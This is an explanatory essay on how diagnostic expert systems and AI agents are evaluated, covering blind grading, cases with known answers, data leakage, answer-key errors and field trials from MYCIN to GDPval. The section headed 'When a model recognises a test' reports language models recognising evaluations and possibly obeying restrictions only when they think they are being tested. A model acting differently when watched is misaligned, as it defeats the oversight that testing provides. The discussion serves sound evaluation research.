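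The natural baseline for an agent is the same model without the added components. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) made this comparison for agents that analysed gene activity in lung cancer, with and without a set of written skills. Two experts rated the work with skills 0.39 points higher, but their ratings of the same work differed by 0.67 points on average. Such disagreement can average out over many pieces of work, but the sample here was small. A standard measure of the experts' agreement was also slightly below zero, so there was no sign that they recognised the same quality. The researchers rightly treated the result as exploratory.

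### Blind grading of agents' professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, is the largest successor to the meningitis study and covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and slide presentations. A typical task took a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from a model and a human expert, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

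The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports far higher scores for later models, with 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Both models have successors, but OpenAI published no score on this benchmark when it launched GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes reported in October 2026.

With 220 tasks, GDPval has far better coverage than a study of ten patients, but its number of comparisons can make the results look more precise than they are. GDPval collected three attempts per model on each task and three grades for each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. If these were independent, a score near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 2 points. If the nine comparisons for a task always came out the same way, there would be only 220 independent results and the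 margin would be almost 7 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two. As with MYCIN, anyone who wants to apply the result to new work should calculate the error over tasks.

Two graders agreed 71 percent of the time, counting a tie against a win or loss as half agreement. This isn't directly comparable with the 59.1 percent in the meningitis study, where evaluators judged whether a treatment was acceptable rather than which of two documents was better. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. As models improve, graders' choices become less reliable, so a study needs more comparisons to detect the same difference.

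Patwardhan and colleagues also had new graders assess GPT-5's work from comparisons it had lost. In 23 percent of the ratings, the new grader preferred the model's work. A second look at GPT-5's wins would presumably have reversed some of those too, so this does not mean that it deserved a higher score. The ratings were more useful for measuring how serious the model's failures were. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but not as good as the human's. About 29 percent of the ratings judged the work bad or catastrophic, and about 3 percent judged it catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a dangerous diagnosis. Like the column for missed infections in the meningitis study, these ratings separate weaker answers from harmful ones, which a win rate cannot do.

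The human baseline is smaller than MYCIN's was. Each task had only one professional's work to compare against, so the score does not show how a second professional would have done. Because ties count for the model, equal skill would produce a score above 50 percent. If graders called 20 percent of comparisons ties, a second professional of equal skill would win or tie 60 percent of the time. A score of 84.9 percent is well above any plausible threshold for equality, but the difference mattered for the models that first approached 50 percent.

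Some medical studies use a wider baseline. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) compared a model with hundreds of physicians on difficult written cases, and then with experts giving second opinions on randomly selected patients in a Boston emergency room. The model did better in both settings. The emergency room patients were selected at random, unlike the ten meningitis cases, so that result is the better guide to ordinary patients.

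Expert time remains the main obstacle. Each GDPval comparison took over an hour, so the 1,980 comparisons for each model required about 2,000 hours of professional work. Later researchers have reduced this time by using language models as judges, as *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) did with the same tasks.

*The Delegation Divide* (2026) used blind human raters to score how far workers could hand tasks over to agents, but did not record which rater scored which task. The researchers therefore could not calculate how much the raters disagreed, which they acknowledged as a limitation. Letsinger could reanalyse the meningitis study only because its researchers had kept each judge's ratings separate.

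Reviewers who see only an agent's output cannot find what it left out. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), reviewers checked an agent's list of the practical effects of medical research. Their agreement on which items were usable was 0.43, where 0 is chance. For one part of the job, finding researchers' online profiles, the study added a human search. In one comparison, the person and the agent each found 82 percent of 33 known profiles. In another, with 46 profiles, the person found 85 percent and the agent 76 percent, mainly because the agent could not search Google Scholar.

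### When the style reveals the author

Hiding the author was easy in the meningitis study because a prescription is a short list of drugs, and putting every list in the same format removed any trace of its source. Longer work is harder to disguise. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names but left the style and content unaltered, because they wanted to keep the models' work as produced. Grok sometimes mentioned its own name, and they warned that graders might also recognise OpenAI's models by their dashes and Claude by its use of the first person.

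Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking the judges to guess who wrote each text. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes CaBot, a system that writes out the reasoning behind a diagnosis. Five physicians read CaBot's discussions of 31 published cases alongside those by human experts in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials, or 26 percent. One physician found "human speech patterns" in a text by CaBot and "AI speech patterns" in the human expert's.

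The physicians guessed correctly only 26 percent of the time, which does not show that the blinding worked. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, and 26 percent is too far below that to be luck. They evidently could tell the two kinds of text apart but attached the wrong labels. They also rated CaBot's discussions higher on all four measures, including the quality of the diagnosis. If they tended to favour what they took for human work, their mistake would have raised CaBot's scores. Alternatively, they may have assumed that the better discussion must be the human one. Reporting the ratings separately for right and wrong guesses would help, though it could not fully separate these explanations.

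Style can also influence judges who don't know who the author is. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with 17 practising hearing specialists on 58 simulated cases in Chinese and English. A language model played the same patient for both. Four audiologists rated the transcripts without knowing the source, with two rating each consultation. The agent scored higher in all 58 cases, averaging 4.30 out of 5 against the specialists' 2.96.

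This design avoids the statistical fault in the meningitis study. Because Li and colleagues compared the agent and a human on each case, their margin of error accounts for variation between cases. The agent's average advantage was 1.35 points, and the true value probably lies between 1.15 and 1.54. But the agent had learned its guidance from practice consultations that a program marked with the same 21-item scheme the judges later used. Its largest gain was for helping patients act on the advice and giving them a written plan, which a fluent writer can easily do in every consultation. It had no clear advantage in avoiding invented statements. It also did better on the safety items, most strikingly on referral. Both judges found a failure to refer patients onward when necessary in 17 human consultations and one of the agent's. So the advantage was not only stylistic, but a fairer test would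 have used a marking scheme that the agent had never practised on.

### When the judges know less than the system

MYCIN's developers counted its advice as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both later turned out to be wrong. This standard works as long as the experts know more than the program. In one of the ten meningitis cases, the best treatment was a combination of two antifungal drugs that had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. MYCIN's rules included the combination, but a judge who had not read those issues could have marked the program down for recommending it.

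Such mistakes limit the score an accurate system can reach. Suppose every question has two possible answers and a judge picks the right one 80 percent of the time. A perfect system would agree with the judge in only 80 percent of cases, while a system that made exactly the judge's mistakes would agree in all of them.

Blind rating is less restrictive than this if judges can recognise a good answer they would not have thought of. The meningitis judges may have done so when they looked ahead at the list of prescriptions. But a wrong answer can also convince judges, and language models are very good at writing convincingly.

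Experts can overlook errors even in answers about their own papers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had ten scientists check a language model's answers to questions about papers the scientists had written. The scientists readily noticed wrong or incomplete answers, but they found some subtle fabrications and faulty citations only after the researchers gave them a list of 20 kinds of error. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. People judging a model's account of somebody else's work are likely to miss more.

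Judges would therefore benefit from a list of likely errors and time to look things up. In the meningitis study, prescribers had no time limit and could use reference books, and judges of an agent's work need the same freedom. Neither measure helps if the whole profession is mistaken. Evaluators can show that a system is more accurate than its judges only by using a reference standard independent of the judges, such as a diagnosis later confirmed by surgery or autopsy.

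## Tests on cases with known answers

Researchers depend less on judges when they can learn the right answer another way. *The Problem of Evaluation* gives the example of a new blood test for liver disease. Researchers try it on patients who are also having a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a piece of the liver to examine it. If the blood test predicts the biopsy result well, future patients may not need the biopsy.

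MYCIN's developers rejected this kind of standard because a sensible prescription can still fail. The standard suits diagnosis better, because surgery or an autopsy can often show whether the patient had the disease.

### INTERNIST-1

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1 during the 1970s to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. It had profiles of more than 500 diseases, each listing the findings that could occur with the disease. The profile rated each finding from 0 to 5 for how strongly it suggested the disease, and from 1 to 5 for how often patients with the disease had it. Each finding also had a separate rating for how important it was to explain.

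The program converted these ratings into points. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, for instance, jaundice was worth 4 points, recent drinking 10 and spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin 10. If the patient had all three but had not lost their appetite, as most patients with the disease do, the program subtracted 15. If the patient also had a moderately important finding that alcoholic hepatitis could not explain, it subtracted another 10:

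4 + 10 + 10 − 15 − 10 = −1

A disease's total mattered only relative to the totals of rival diseases that could explain the same findings. When one disease led its nearest rival by 90 points, the program accepted it, set aside the findings it explained and repeated the process on the remaining findings. Otherwise, it prompted the user for more information.

Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested the program on difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published. In each published case, an invited expert works towards a diagnosis from the patient's history and test results, and a pathologist then reveals the answer. The developers had already used many such cases to improve INTERNIST-1, so they tested it on cases from 1969, a year they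 had never used, and left the knowledge base unchanged until they had finished.

They started with 42 cases but dropped 23 in which at least one major diagnosis was missing from the knowledge base. The program could not diagnose a disease it had no profile for, so they considered those cases unfair. The remaining 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses in total.

| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's clinicians | Invited experts |
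| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses given | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 58 percent of the diagnoses, the clinicians 65 percent and the invited experts 81 percent. With so few patients, the gap between the program and the clinicians could easily be due to chance. Under the independent standard, the program also received credit for seven correct diagnoses that the clinicians or the invited expert had missed. A panel that had missed the same diagnoses might have marked them as errors.

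Dropping the 23 cases made the program look better than a user would have found it. Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If INTERNIST-1 found 58 percent of the diseases it had profiles for, then its success rate over all diseases would be at most about

0.75 × 0.58 = 0.44

or 44 percent. It could be lower still, because the program would try to explain the findings of an unknown disease with the diseases it had.

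Known answers also helped the developers trace the program's mistakes. The most common, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case, the program accepted a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, and attributed the patient's low potassium to it. Low potassium can help bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause.

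### Four programs on the same patients

By the 1990s, companies were selling diagnostic programs to doctors. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1. Ten experts wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases involving real patients. They chose the cases to cover the major organ systems equally, according to *Decision Support Systems* (Heathfield, 1995). The correct diagnosis came from a definitive test or an autopsy, or from agreement among experts when no test could settle it, so the standard depended partly on opinion.

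Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The researchers scored whether the correct diagnosis was anywhere on the list and what share of the list the experts considered relevant. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* also gives approximate results for the top of the list.

| Measure | Range across the four programs |
| --- | --- |
| Correct diagnosis was in the knowledge base | 73–91% of cases |
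| Correct diagnosis was anywhere on the list | 52–71% of cases |
| Correct diagnosis was among the first 5 or 10 | about 35–45% of cases |
| Listed diagnoses that experts considered relevant | 19–37% |

Unlike the Pittsburgh group, Berner and colleagues kept the cases whose diagnoses were missing from a program, which can lower its score considerably. Suppose a program has profiles for the diagnoses in 80 of 100 cases and lists the right one in 60. It scores 60 percent if the researchers count every case, but 75 percent if they drop the 20 it could not have solved. The 60 percent figure is more useful to a doctor, who cannot know in advance whether the program includes a patient's disease. A developer deciding whether to add diseases or improve the reasoning would learn more from the 75 percent figure.

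Heathfield reports that the programs failed to include the correct diagnosis in nine cases. These must be the cases that all four programs missed, because even the best one missed about 30 of the 105. Three diagnoses were in none of the knowledge bases, so in about six cases at least one program had a profile for the correct diagnosis but still failed to list it. *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Berner, Jackson and Algina, 1996) reports that a program was more likely to produce the correct diagnosis if its knowledge base contained it, but that longer lists of diagnoses were no more likely to include the correct one.

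The programs were more useful for reminding doctors of possible diagnoses than for making the diagnosis. On average, each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant. The doctor had to pick these out from a list that was mostly irrelevant.

### Why hard cases misrepresent daily work

Miller and colleagues warned against using the journal's cases to validate a program for clinical use. Editors choose the cases because they are instructive, so rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones appear far more often than in a clinic. Every patient also has something to diagnose. A program that suspected a rare disease in everybody could do well on such a test but cause a great deal of harm in practice.

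Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a serious rare disease. A program detects it in 85 percent of them, but also reports it in 10 percent of the other 990. It will be right about 8.5 patients and wrong about 99:

8.5 / (8.5 + 99) = 0.08

Only 8 percent of the system's warnings are correct. A test that includes only seriously ill patients can measure the share of them that the system flags (85 percent), but not the share of other patients that it flags by mistake (10 percent).

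The articles also leave out much of the work of diagnosis, because somebody has already decided which questions and tests were worth reporting. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, the study that introduced CaBot, measured how much this matters by revealing 377 cases in stages. OpenAI's o3 model listed the correct diagnosis in 27 percent of cases after the first stage, and that rate rose by 28 percentage points over the next four. A test that supplies the whole article does not show whether a system would have gathered that information itself.

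### Language models on the same kind of case

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation, designed at Microsoft, that addresses the last problem. The researchers took 304 of the journal's cases and gave the system only two or three sentences about each patient. The system then had to ask questions and order medical tests. A second language model, which had the whole article, supplied the results. A third compared the final diagnosis with the published one, and the researchers added up what the medical tests would have cost.

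| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 with simple instructions | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in Microsoft's scaffold, lower-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in Microsoft's scaffold, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The scaffold had o3 play five doctors with different jobs, such as challenging the leading diagnosis and objecting to expensive tests. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the scaffold, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the scaffold, it asked the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmed the answer for $795.

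The comparison with physicians is the weakest part of the study. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines and other online sources, because they could have found the published answers. The physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case. By contrast, the invited experts in the INTERNIST-1 study had the full write-up and found 81 percent of the diagnoses. The two groups' scores are not directly comparable, because the conditions and scoring differed, but the human score clearly depends on who takes the test and what help they have. Nori and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that they could not measure false alarms, because none of the patients was healthy.

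CaBot's developers also tested it on 72 patients whose doctors could not diagnose them and had referred them to a national research programme. Given only the referral letter, CaBot named the programme's specific diagnosis or gene in 64 percent of cases. These patients are a better test than published puzzles, but the reference standard was weaker because for 46 of them the answer was only a suggestion that specialists had made from the records. Some letters also mentioned the diagnosis. In a group of 26 cases where the letter did not, CaBot named it in 8, or 31 percent.

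Cases with known diagnoses can test a system's diagnosis, but not the rest of its advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore used a language model, calibrated against physicians' ratings, to score complete second opinions on 190 published cases with known diagnoses. GPT-5.6-Sol did best of the eight models on every part of the report. Asking for a structured report improved the advice on managing the patient most. But there was no pathologist's answer to check that advice against, so scoring it again depended on judgement.

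Ordinary hospital records include fewer unusual patients than published cases do. In the study of medical guidelines by Zhang and colleagues, agents diagnosed three diseases from such records, and 55.6 percent of their diagnoses were correct. Using the guidelines to choose the best of several attempts raised this to 77.5 percent. The agents used much smaller models than the strongest available, so their lower scores do not show that ordinary patients are harder to diagnose than published ones. But a high score on famous cases does not guarantee that a different model will do well on routine work.

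### When the answers are in the training data

INTERNIST-1's developers knew which cases they had already used, so they could choose a year whose cases were new to the program. Researchers testing a language model usually can't do this because its developer has not published all the training data. Even if the original article about a case is behind a paywall, the model may have learned the answer from a textbook or a student's notes.

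Such leakage raises the score without improving the model's ability. Suppose a model can work out 60 percent of cases, and also remembers the answers to a random 20 percent of them. Its score will be

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.68

or 68 percent, although it would solve only 60 percent of new cases.

Researchers can look for leakage by comparing models' scores on old and new questions. On a popular test of school mathematics, some models scored several points lower on the new questions, while the strongest models did about equally well on both. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent of the journal's cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The systems did at least as well on these as on the older ones. CaBot's developers also found little difference in performance between older and newer cases.

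These results make it unlikely that memory explains most of the scores, but they cannot rule out a smaller effect. With 56 cases and a success rate of around 80 percent, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The newer cases may also have been easier, which would hide some leakage.

An agent can also find the answer during the test. The database of medical research that CaBot searched contained some of the case reports, so its developers had to exclude them. For the same reason, Nori and colleagues barred the physicians from using search engines, and an agent that can search the web needs similar restrictions.

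### Training towards the test

Even if no test questions leak, developers can raise a score by adjusting the system until it does well on a particular test. Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that Jack Myers, the physician who led the medical work on INTERNIST-1, refused to tune the knowledge base to improve results on specific cases. When the program missed a confirmed diagnosis, Myers looked for gaps in its disease profiles but filled them only with facts from the medical literature. A finding went into a profile only if two separate groups had reported it.

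Language model developers have no equally simple rule, because nobody can check each change to a model's weights against the literature. Developers often train models on many tasks that resemble public benchmarks, which can teach a useful general skill or habits that work only in the benchmark's format. The AI audiologist in the previous section practised with the same marking scheme that the judges later used, so its score could reflect both general skill and habits specific to that scheme.

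Choosing between versions of a model has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 100 questions, and each has a true success rate of 70 percent. If their results vary independently, the best score will average about 79 percent. Publishing only that score would overstate the model's ability by about 9 points, even if nobody cheated. Testing the chosen version on questions that weren't used to choose it would remove the exaggeration.

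### When a model recognises a test

MYCIN applied the same rules whether the patient was real or invented, but a language model may behave differently if its input resembles a test. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported models whose written reasoning included statements that a situation was probably an evaluation. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition. A model that does well on a test may therefore behave worse in ordinary use.

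Recognising that a case is a test matters less when the test measures knowledge, because it does not give the model the diagnosis. It matters more when the test measures whether an agent obeys its restrictions, since the agent may obey them only when it appears to be under test. Even in diagnosis, however, a model that recognises the style of a journal puzzle could reasonably favour rare diseases, which would help it in the test but mislead it in a clinic.

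### When the answer key is wrong

Tests with known answers depend on those answers being right. CaBot's developers used a language model to write many of the questions in their benchmark. Two physicians checked a random sample of 50 questions from each of two sets and found one invalid question in each sample. That suggests an error rate of 2 percent, but with samples this small, the true rate in each set could be from nearly zero to about 11 percent.

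A few errors in a test's answer key matter little while systems make many mistakes, but they matter more as systems improve. Suppose the key to a 1,000-question test is wrong on 20 questions, and two systems answer all 20 correctly. If one system gets 100 of the other questions wrong, it will appear to make 120 mistakes, one-sixth of them due to errors in the key. If the better system gets only 10 wrong, it will appear to make 30, two-thirds of them due to errors in the key.

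Researchers can find errors in the answer key by rechecking the answers marked wrong, but they should also recheck a sample of those marked right. If they recheck only the answers marked wrong, corrections can only raise the score, and they miss cases where the model and the key share an error. When a model repeats an unusual mistake from the key, the key may have been in its training data.

Scoring against a correct answer key still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same disease. Nori and colleagues had o3 make this decision and compared its decisions with physicians' decisions on 112 diagnoses. o3 and the physicians disagreed on five, and in four of these the physicians considered o3 too strict. Deciding whether two diagnoses match is a much narrower judgement than deciding whether a treatment is acceptable, which is why agreement was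 so much higher than in the meningitis study.

### Hidden, fresh and simulated cases

Keeping a test secret prevents developers from training on its exact questions. CaBot's developers keep a private version of their benchmark for this reason and score the models that others submit. But the questions come from published cases, so a model may still have learned the diagnoses. Secrecy helps most when the cases are unpublished too. Even then, people submitting models can enter many versions and keep the one with the best score.

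Fresh cases are the best protection against leakage, but they are scarce. The journal supplied only 56 cases from 2024 and 2025 for the Microsoft test, and these will enter the training data of later models. Like the older cases, they are puzzles that editors chose for their difficulty.

Simulation can supply as many new cases as a tester wants. Rushby suggested it for devices that engineers understand well enough to model, such as electrical circuits. The tester puts a fault into the simulated circuit, calculates the symptoms, gives only the symptoms to the expert system and compares the system's diagnosis with the fault. Using the simulation to work backwards from symptoms to faults is much harder, because if each of 30 components can either work or fail, there are more than a billion combinations to try. A simulation can therefore be too slow to diagnose faults and still be an excellent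 source of test cases.

The answers are certain only if the simulation is accurate. Two different faults can also produce the same symptoms, so a tester should accept any diagnosis that reproduces them. Medicine has no comparably accurate model of a patient. QMR could generate artificial patients for students to diagnose, but testing a program on patients generated from its own disease profiles would only show that it could recover what its developers had put in. The Microsoft test used simulation more narrowly. When a system ordered a test that the article did not mention, the model supplying the results invented a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of the model's replies and flagged eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis. However, a result invented to be plausible is less likely than a real one to be surprising.

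Simulation is more practical for software agents. A tester can plant a bug in working code, or create an artificial company with its own files and email, and have a program check what the agent does. The agent cannot have memorised a newly created case. However, making more cases does not help if the developer has trained the agent on thousands from the same generator, or if the artificial company is tidy enough for the model to recognise it as a test.

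Recent cases from ordinary work avoid more of these problems than any other kind. They are too new to be in the training data, they include the easy diagnoses and healthy patients that journals leave out, and they contain few signs that the model is being tested. But months can pass before surgery or the course of a long illness confirms a diagnosis, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model.

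## Acceptance tests, field trials and everyday use

A system that does well on test cases can still fail in use, because people have no time for it or because they need something that nobody thought to test. *The Problem of Evaluation* therefore divides the life of an expert system into nine stages. Gaschnig and colleagues, whose work Rushby summarises, give almost the same list:

1. Design the system and decide how to judge its success.
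2. Build a prototype to show that the approach can work.
3. Refine it on informal cases, with comments from experts and friendly users.
4. Formally evaluate its performance.
5. Formally evaluate whether the intended users accept it.
6. Run it for a long period in a trial setting.
7. Measure its effects on a larger group of users.
8. Revise it for wide distribution.
9. Release it, with firm plans for maintenance.

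Rushby explains that the order matters because users may reject a system either for its poor advice or because it is awkward to use. If the developers have already shown at stage 4 that the advice is good, they know that a rejection at stage 5 has some other cause.

In the early 1980s, many systems had never got past stage 3, according to *The Problem of Evaluation*. Only a few had had a formal performance test, chiefly MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, which helped geologists look for minerals. Essentially none had had a formal test with their intended users. Digital was already using R1 every day to configure its computers.

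### How Digital accepted R1

Digital let customers choose from about 400 components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. R1 took an order, added any missing parts and drew diagrams showing where everything went. *The Formative Years* describes how McDermott and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built it. They promised Digital a program that would configure at least 75 percent of orders correctly by the end of September 1979.

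According to Rushby, the acceptance plan was for 12 experts to check R1's work on 50 orders. The developers would correct the faults, and three weeks later the experts would check 50 new orders, repeating the process until the results were good enough. In practice, each round used only the last ten orders Digital had received. Digital accepted R1 after five rounds.

McDermott says the panel had six experts. They needed eight hours to check the first order, two for the second and about one for each of the others, which may be why the rounds shrank. They found 12 mistakes in the 50 orders. If each mistake was in a different order, R1 got 38 orders right, or 76 percent, just above the promised 75 percent. With a sample of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 87 percent.

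The developers also repaired R1 between rounds, so the panel never checked all 50 orders against one version of the program. Rushby concluded that Digital had confused testing for development with testing for acceptance. He added that many of the orders were trivial, the experts disagreed about the right configurations, and the eventual users were too little involved in the tests.

People at Digital expected R1 to reach at least 90 percent soon afterwards. Instead, between May and December 1980, staff at the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Only the first three were faults in R1 or its data, so the share of orders that exposed such a fault was roughly

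0.40 × 3/5 = 0.24

or 24 percent, the same as 12 mistakes in 50 orders. The match is partly luck, because the program and the orders had both changed, and some orders may have had several faults. Still, the acceptance test seems to have measured R1 fairly well, and Digital misread the result. Fixing 12 mistakes did little for the next order, because R1 had met only a tiny fraction of the orders it might receive.

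Rushby adds that a year after acceptance, a human expert was still reviewing R1's configurations and changing 40 to 50 percent of them. Nobody knew whether the technicians who assembled the computers followed its detailed layouts.

Daily use also exposed a mistake in what the developers had set out to build. About 20 percent of orders were incomplete, and one of R1's main purposes was to supply the missing parts. A panel checking the resulting configurations for correctness would have passed them, but the plant could not use them because it normally assembled what it could and contacted the customer about the rest. The developers learned this from a manager's complaint in July 1980. They changed R1 to configure each incomplete order a second time, leaving out the components that depended on missing parts.

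### Keeping XCON up to date

R1, which Digital later renamed XCON, had about 750 rules when the company tested it. A rewrite cut this to 500, but the program had grown to 850 rules by the end of 1980 and 6,200 by 1987. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) classifies 2,500 of the added rules. About half refined the program's existing knowledge, 35 percent covered new types of computer, and 15 percent covered new tasks, such as planning where to put the cabinets in a room.

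By 1987, about half of the 6,200 rules in Digital's program changed every year. That is about 12 rules per working day, so rerunning old cases after each change had to be part of the daily routine. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it had become so hard to modify that Digital was writing a successor in a new language.

The work also needed people with the right training. Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that nobody in Digital's first maintenance group knew the language R1 was written in. The group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. Digital later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

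Digital nearly cancelled the XCON project three times, according to Bobrow and colleagues, because people expected an expert and saw a program that kept making mistakes. By 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work, XCON was configuring over 97 percent of the orders for VAX-11 computers. That figure measures how widely Digital used XCON, not how often its configurations were right. Bobrow and colleagues also report that configuration became faster and more accurate, and they considered the high maintenance cost well worth it.

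### Why nobody used MYCIN

R1 was used for many years after a weak acceptance test, but MYCIN was never put into everyday use despite three formal evaluations. Its developers had intended to test it on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on its infectious disease rules in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their book on the project, gives the reasons.

A consultation with MYCIN took too long, and phoning a specialist was easier. The physician usually had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of them about results already stored on other computers in the same building. MYCIN also controlled the order of the questions, so a physician who knew the key fact had to wait for the program to reach it.

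Hospitals did not have the kind of computer that MYCIN needed, and the program covered too few infections to justify buying one. Physicians at the developers' teaching hospital either did not need help choosing antibiotics or did not want it, so the group designed for doctors elsewhere, whom it rarely met. Medical funders wanted a finished product, and after the first three years only the computer science work had funding. By 1977, the project's physicians were moving to other work.

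None of these reasons concerns the quality of the advice. The developers write that they had been naive to expect doctors to adopt a program because it was needed and performed well. Their nine stages put acceptability after performance. This order makes a rejection easier to explain, but it delays the discovery of problems that a few days on a ward would have revealed. For example, an informal trial with busy doctors at stage 3 could have shown that 60 typed questions were too many.

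Outsiders who use a system can also find faults that well-chosen test cases do not reveal. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, deliberately entered amniotic fluid as the source of a male patient's sample, and MYCIN accepted it. MYCIN's formal evaluations could not have revealed this fault because they used the records of real patients.

Later systems from the same group fitted better into doctors' routines. PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests, took its data directly from the instruments. The developers of ONCOCIN, the cancer program, tried a version that let the physician write a treatment plan and interrupted only if that plan was much worse than its own.

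### What became of the early commercial systems

Commercial developers had similar trouble. In a survey published in 1995, Gill traced by telephone an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. Most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned by 1992, while about a third were still thriving.

Gill identified the main causes of the losses as users who did not accept the system, developers who left, difficulty in moving from development to maintenance, and changes in the company's priorities. Technical failure and poor economic returns did not explain most of the losses. A system could meet its technical goals and still fall out of use within five years, so the findings do not show that two-thirds of the systems would have failed a test of their advice.

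*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* is more encouraging. It records 440 systems in use and includes reports of tasks cut from days to minutes. But it drew on published accounts, and people are more likely to write about a system that works. A system in use when it was described may also have been abandoned two years later. Gill's method is better for judging survival because it started with a fixed list of systems and followed up the failures too.

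### A trial with 16,737 patients

One diagnostic program did get a large trial in hospitals. Tim de Dombal and colleagues at Leeds developed it for patients with sudden abdominal pain, whose doctors have to decide quickly whether to operate. A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms on a form, and the program calculated the probability of each disease by comparing them with data on 6,000 earlier patients, rather than by applying if-then rules.

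*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes how more than 250 doctors in eight British centres used a diagnostic program. In four of the hospitals, the study compared a baseline period of about a year with a two-year test period. Altogether, it included 4,075 patients from before the program was introduced and 12,662 from after.

| Measure | Baseline | Test period |
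| --- | --- | --- |
| First doctor's diagnosis was correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis after investigation was correct | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix had burst before surgery (appendicitis patients) | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Serious management errors | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The trial measured what happened to patients as well as what doctors wrote down, which makes it more informative than any test on paper cases. The results were also similar across the hospitals. But the 22 percent fall in deaths reported in the paper's summary could easily have been chance. And because the main comparison was between two periods, anything else that changed when the hospitals began using the program could have caused the improvement.

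A good deal did change. Doctors began to use structured forms, and some received regular feedback on their accuracy. In the other four centres, Adams and colleagues tried to separate these effects by giving different groups of doctors different combinations. The first diagnosis was correct in 45.7 percent of cases at baseline, 56.7 percent with forms alone and 64.8 percent with forms and the computer. The share of the gain that came with the forms was therefore

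(56.7 − 45.7) / (64.8 − 45.7) = 0.58

or 58 percent. Where doctors had forms, computer and feedback, every hospital averaged at least 68 percent. The researchers' own statistical analysis found that forms and computer contributed about equally.

The program cannot have affected most patients directly. Adams and colleagues report 5,739 cases in which somebody ran it and the final diagnosis was known, or 45 percent of the patients in the test period. The diagnosis it ranked most probable was right in 68.2 percent of these cases. Surgical teams were right in 74.2 percent after investigation, but their figure covers a wider set of patients and the program had less information.

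Patients of the same doctor also tend to resemble each other statistically, because one doctor's habits affect them all. With about 67 patients per doctor, even a small correlation of 0.05 between them would inflate the variance by a factor of

1 + (67 − 1) × 0.05 = 4.3

and 16,737 patients would carry about as much information as 3,900 independent ones. A rise of 20 points in accuracy easily survives this correction, but a small difference might not. Adams and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and also that people may work better when they know that somebody is studying them.

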